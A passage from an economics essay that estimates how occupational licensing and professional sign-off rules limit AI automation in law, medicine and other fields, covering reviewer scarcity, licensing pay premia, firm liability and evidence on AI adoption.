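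If lawyers match this average, all tasks take equally long, and half of the judging concerns work a lawyer must sign, sign-off rules would reserve about 19% of a lawyer's time. The one-half share is a guess. The figure would be 38% if all the judging needed a signature and just under 10% if only a quarter did. The estimate leaves out court appearances, which the law also reserves for lawyers.

If AI did everything else at no cost, the labour cost of legal work could fall by at most 81%.

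Health care, law, engineering, and business and finance together have about 11 million licence holders. If sign-off rules reserved 19% of their time too, that would equal about 2.1 million full-time jobs, or 1.3% of US employment. If the rules reserved 38%, the share of employment would be 2.6%. These figures are probably too high for nurses, who do a lot of physical work, and too low for therapists in states that bar AI from whole tasks. They also include review that firms would pay for without a rule, so the amount of automation that the rules prevent directly is smaller.

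### When reviewers become scarce

A rule that requires little of a professional's time can still account for most of a service's cost. In the earlier example of an office where a junior employee drafts and a professional reviews, the $10 review is 44% of the $22.50 total. If AI writes the draft for 50 cents, the review is 95% of the total. A 20% rise in the reviewer's pay would then add 19% to the cost of a case, up from 9%.

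Gan models what happens when AI produces more work than people can check. The share of outputs that receive a check is

m + (1 − m) × V/(κG), up to a maximum of 1,

where m is the share that software can check, V is the human time available for checking, κ is the time one check takes, and G is the number of outputs. In Gan's example, software can check 20% of outputs and people have half the time they need for the rest, so 60% receive a check. If AI doubles the number of outputs, the share falls to 40%.

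Per-case review by law in effect sets m to zero, because a check by software does not count.

But AI also frees up professionals' time. If it reduces their work from 15 minutes per case to 3, the same people can handle five times as many cases. Their time becomes scarcer than before only if the number of cases grows more than fivefold. With the earlier figures, the cost of a case falls from $50 to $10.50. If clients receive the whole saving, the elasticity of demand would have to exceed

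ln 5 ÷ ln(50/10.50) ≈ 1.03,

which means that each 1% fall in price must bring in slightly more than 1% more cases. Prescription renewals would probably not meet this condition, because the number of patients limits them. Small legal claims might, since lawyers' fees now deter most people with a $50 dispute. Where demand grows less than this, the professionals would have spare time, and their pay could fall.

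Where demand does grow enough, the supply of reviewers may take years to catch up. Economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, report that between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%, but traditional medical schools increased their first-year places by only 34%. These schools had 2.3 applicants for each place in 2025, so a lack of interest does not explain the shortage of places.

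AI could also reduce the number of future reviewers, because junior staff learn to judge work partly by doing it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed US payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed jobs. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, but the study does not establish that AI caused the gap.

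Gan's model predicts that the number of senior reviewers would fall only once the missing recruits would have become senior, though this prediction is untested. In one illustrative scenario, half of the eventual decline takes about another 21 years. AI may need much less checking by then, but a law that still required a signature would require people qualified to give it.

### Pay, prices and quality

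Licensing already raises pay. Hartley and Kleiner found that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers (*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, 2026). Their survey data cover 44 countries, where the share of workers with licenses ranges from about 14% in Denmark to more than 40% in India and South Africa. Norris and Timmons found that the pay premium for licensed American workers rose significantly between 1983 and 2019 in high-paying occupations but not in lower-paying ones. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* estimates that a 10% increase in licensing restrictions raises hourly wages by 3.3%.

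This premium is only a small part of the cost floor, most of which comes from requiring the reviewer's time at all. If a reviewer's $200 an hour includes a premium of 6% to 19%, the same person would cost $168 to $189 without it, and a 3-minute review would cost $8.40 to $9.43 instead of $10.

Higher pay can also mean higher prices. Joslin and McKenna, in *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways*, cite research that associates limits on what dental hygienists may do with a 12% increase in the cost of basic dental care. That figure is within the range of price increases for children's check-ups in states that restrict nurse practitioners.

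Economists disagree about whether licensing improves the work customers receive. Joslin and McKenna accept that early licensing improved the work of doctors and midwives, but find little benefit from its later spread to less risky jobs. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists studies in its *Appendix C* that mostly find no effect on quality, though some find a positive effect.

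*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) gives a more favourable estimate of what customers receive. It studied occupations that states license to different degrees and found that customers' higher willingness to pay offset 80% of the price increase. If licensing raised the price of a $100 service to $110, customers would value the service $8 more and be $2 worse off. Licensing still reduced the total value that workers and customers gained from the occupation by 12%, and workers bore most of the loss. Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of quality, because customers may trust a licence more than they should.

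In a presentation on the Wisconsin Legislature's website, Nunn points out that the estimate does not apply to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine. Many of the strictest sign-off rules cover those occupations, so studies of hairdressers or florists are weak evidence about whether a doctor's signature is worth its cost.

### Would firms review the work anyway?

Repealing a sign-off rule would change little if firms would keep people involved anyway. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) supports the idea that they would, using a model in which a firm weighs the benefit of using AI against the damages it expects to pay for errors. In the model, automation drops sharply for tasks with strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm even if it was careful. The drop follows from the model's assumptions, and the paper does not measure how much firms actually automate.

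*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* helps separate a firm's own caution from its legal duties. It adds the risks of errors, regulatory violations and damage to the firm's reputation to the price of the AI. Suppose AI would save a firm $40 per case, but the firm expects errors to cost $5, regulatory penalties $50 and damage to its reputation $3. The firm would lose $18 per case by automating. Without the sign-off rule it would gain $32, so the rule prevents automation. If errors cost $60 instead, the firm would lose money by automating even without the rule.

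The argument that firms would review anyway therefore gets weaker as AI makes fewer errors.

### Can customers avoid the rule?

Customers can avoid some licensed professionals by using AI themselves. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth gives the example of asking ChatGPT to write a contract for funeral services. A regulator could order an unlicensed person to stop writing contracts for others, but when a chatbot writes the contract, it is less clear whether the regulator should pursue the user or the developer.

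Regulators can stop a business by requiring its founder to get a licence. Allensworth describes a Tennessee start-up that sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals to keep out people such as known sex offenders. The state's board for alarm installers decided that the founder needed an installer's licence, which would have taken months to get. Competitors caught up in the meantime, and the founder said the board had effectively shut down the business.

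Customers can use AI directly when they need only information or may act for themselves, as people without lawyers can in court, but not when someone else, such as a pharmacist or an investor, needs a licensed professional's signature. The rules therefore hold back automation less in everyday legal advice than in prescribing or auditing.

### Will states relax the rules?

A visible cost might persuade legislators to change a rule. If a $10.50 bill listed $10 for a review that almost never found anything, customers might well complain. However, *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025), which studied laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020, found that states seldom repealed licensing requirements and eventually replaced more than half of their milder rules, such as registration, with licences. The share of the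 workforce in occupations that require a licence rose from about 5% in 1950 to over 20%. The Minneapolis Fed's *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* reports that this growth has levelled off in recent years, but that repeal remains quite rare.

New competition can lead to more licensing. Carollo and colleagues found that states were more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought more workers into it. In nine major occupations, the chance of regulation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association formed. If professions respond to AI as they did to immigrant workers, cheap automated work could lead to stricter rules. States also tended to license occupations earlier when mistakes could do customers more harm, so the professions' self-interest is not the only explanation.

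A state or regulator can keep the licence requirement and relax only the sign-off. FINRA's proposal on brokers' advertisements would do this, and Medicare now accepts supervision by video for most services. These changes may be easier to pass than a repeal of licensing because the professionals keep their exclusive right to the work. Allensworth says medical boards resisted telemedicine until demand during the pandemic made their objections hard to sustain. Even then, doctors needed a licence in the patient's state. A sudden shortage of reviewers may therefore do more to change the rules than a gradual rise in the cost of hiring them.

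### Evidence on AI adoption and jobs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure directly whether licensed occupations adopt AI more slowly, or lose fewer jobs to it, than similar unlicensed ones, and the indirect evidence is limited.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimates how much each occupation uses AI agents, based on configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adoption was lower in occupations that require at least a master's degree than in those that require a bachelor's. Some of the occupations that require a master's also require a licence, but the study did not test the effect of licensing. Adoption depended more on whether current AI tools could do an occupation's tasks than on its wages or education. GitHub is also a poor source of data on how doctors and lawyers use AI.

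*The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey of Danish workers. About a year after ChatGPT's launch, 65% of marketing professionals had used it for work, compared with 12% of financial advisers. Regulation may explain some of the difference, but the two jobs also involve different tasks and different amounts of confidential data. The figures are now several years old.

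The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reports no separate results for licensed occupations. The gap between more and less exposed young workers shrinks when the researchers control for education. Many licensed professions require long study, so in a simple comparison of licensed and unlicensed occupations, an effect of education could look like an effect of the licence.

Recessions provide the closest evidence on whether licences protect jobs. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* compares licensed and unlicensed workers across states with different laws. Licensing prevented a rise in unemployment among licensed workers of 0.82 percentage points during the COVID-19 recession and 1.11 points during the Great Recession. The paper attributes this to employers being allowed to replace an unlicensed worker with a licensed one, but not the reverse.

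AI is also an unlicensed substitute, so a licence might give similar protection against it. But the law often lets an employer keep one licensed person to sign and use AI to do the work of several others. The R Street Institute, the think tank that published Joslin and McKenna's paper, argues that licensing can also make it harder for people who lose their jobs to AI to move into growing occupations.

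Researchers could study AI in the same way, by comparing an occupation in states that license it and states that do not. This would not work for doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them. For doctors, researchers could instead compare states that require review of AI-assisted medical records, as Texas does, with states that do not.
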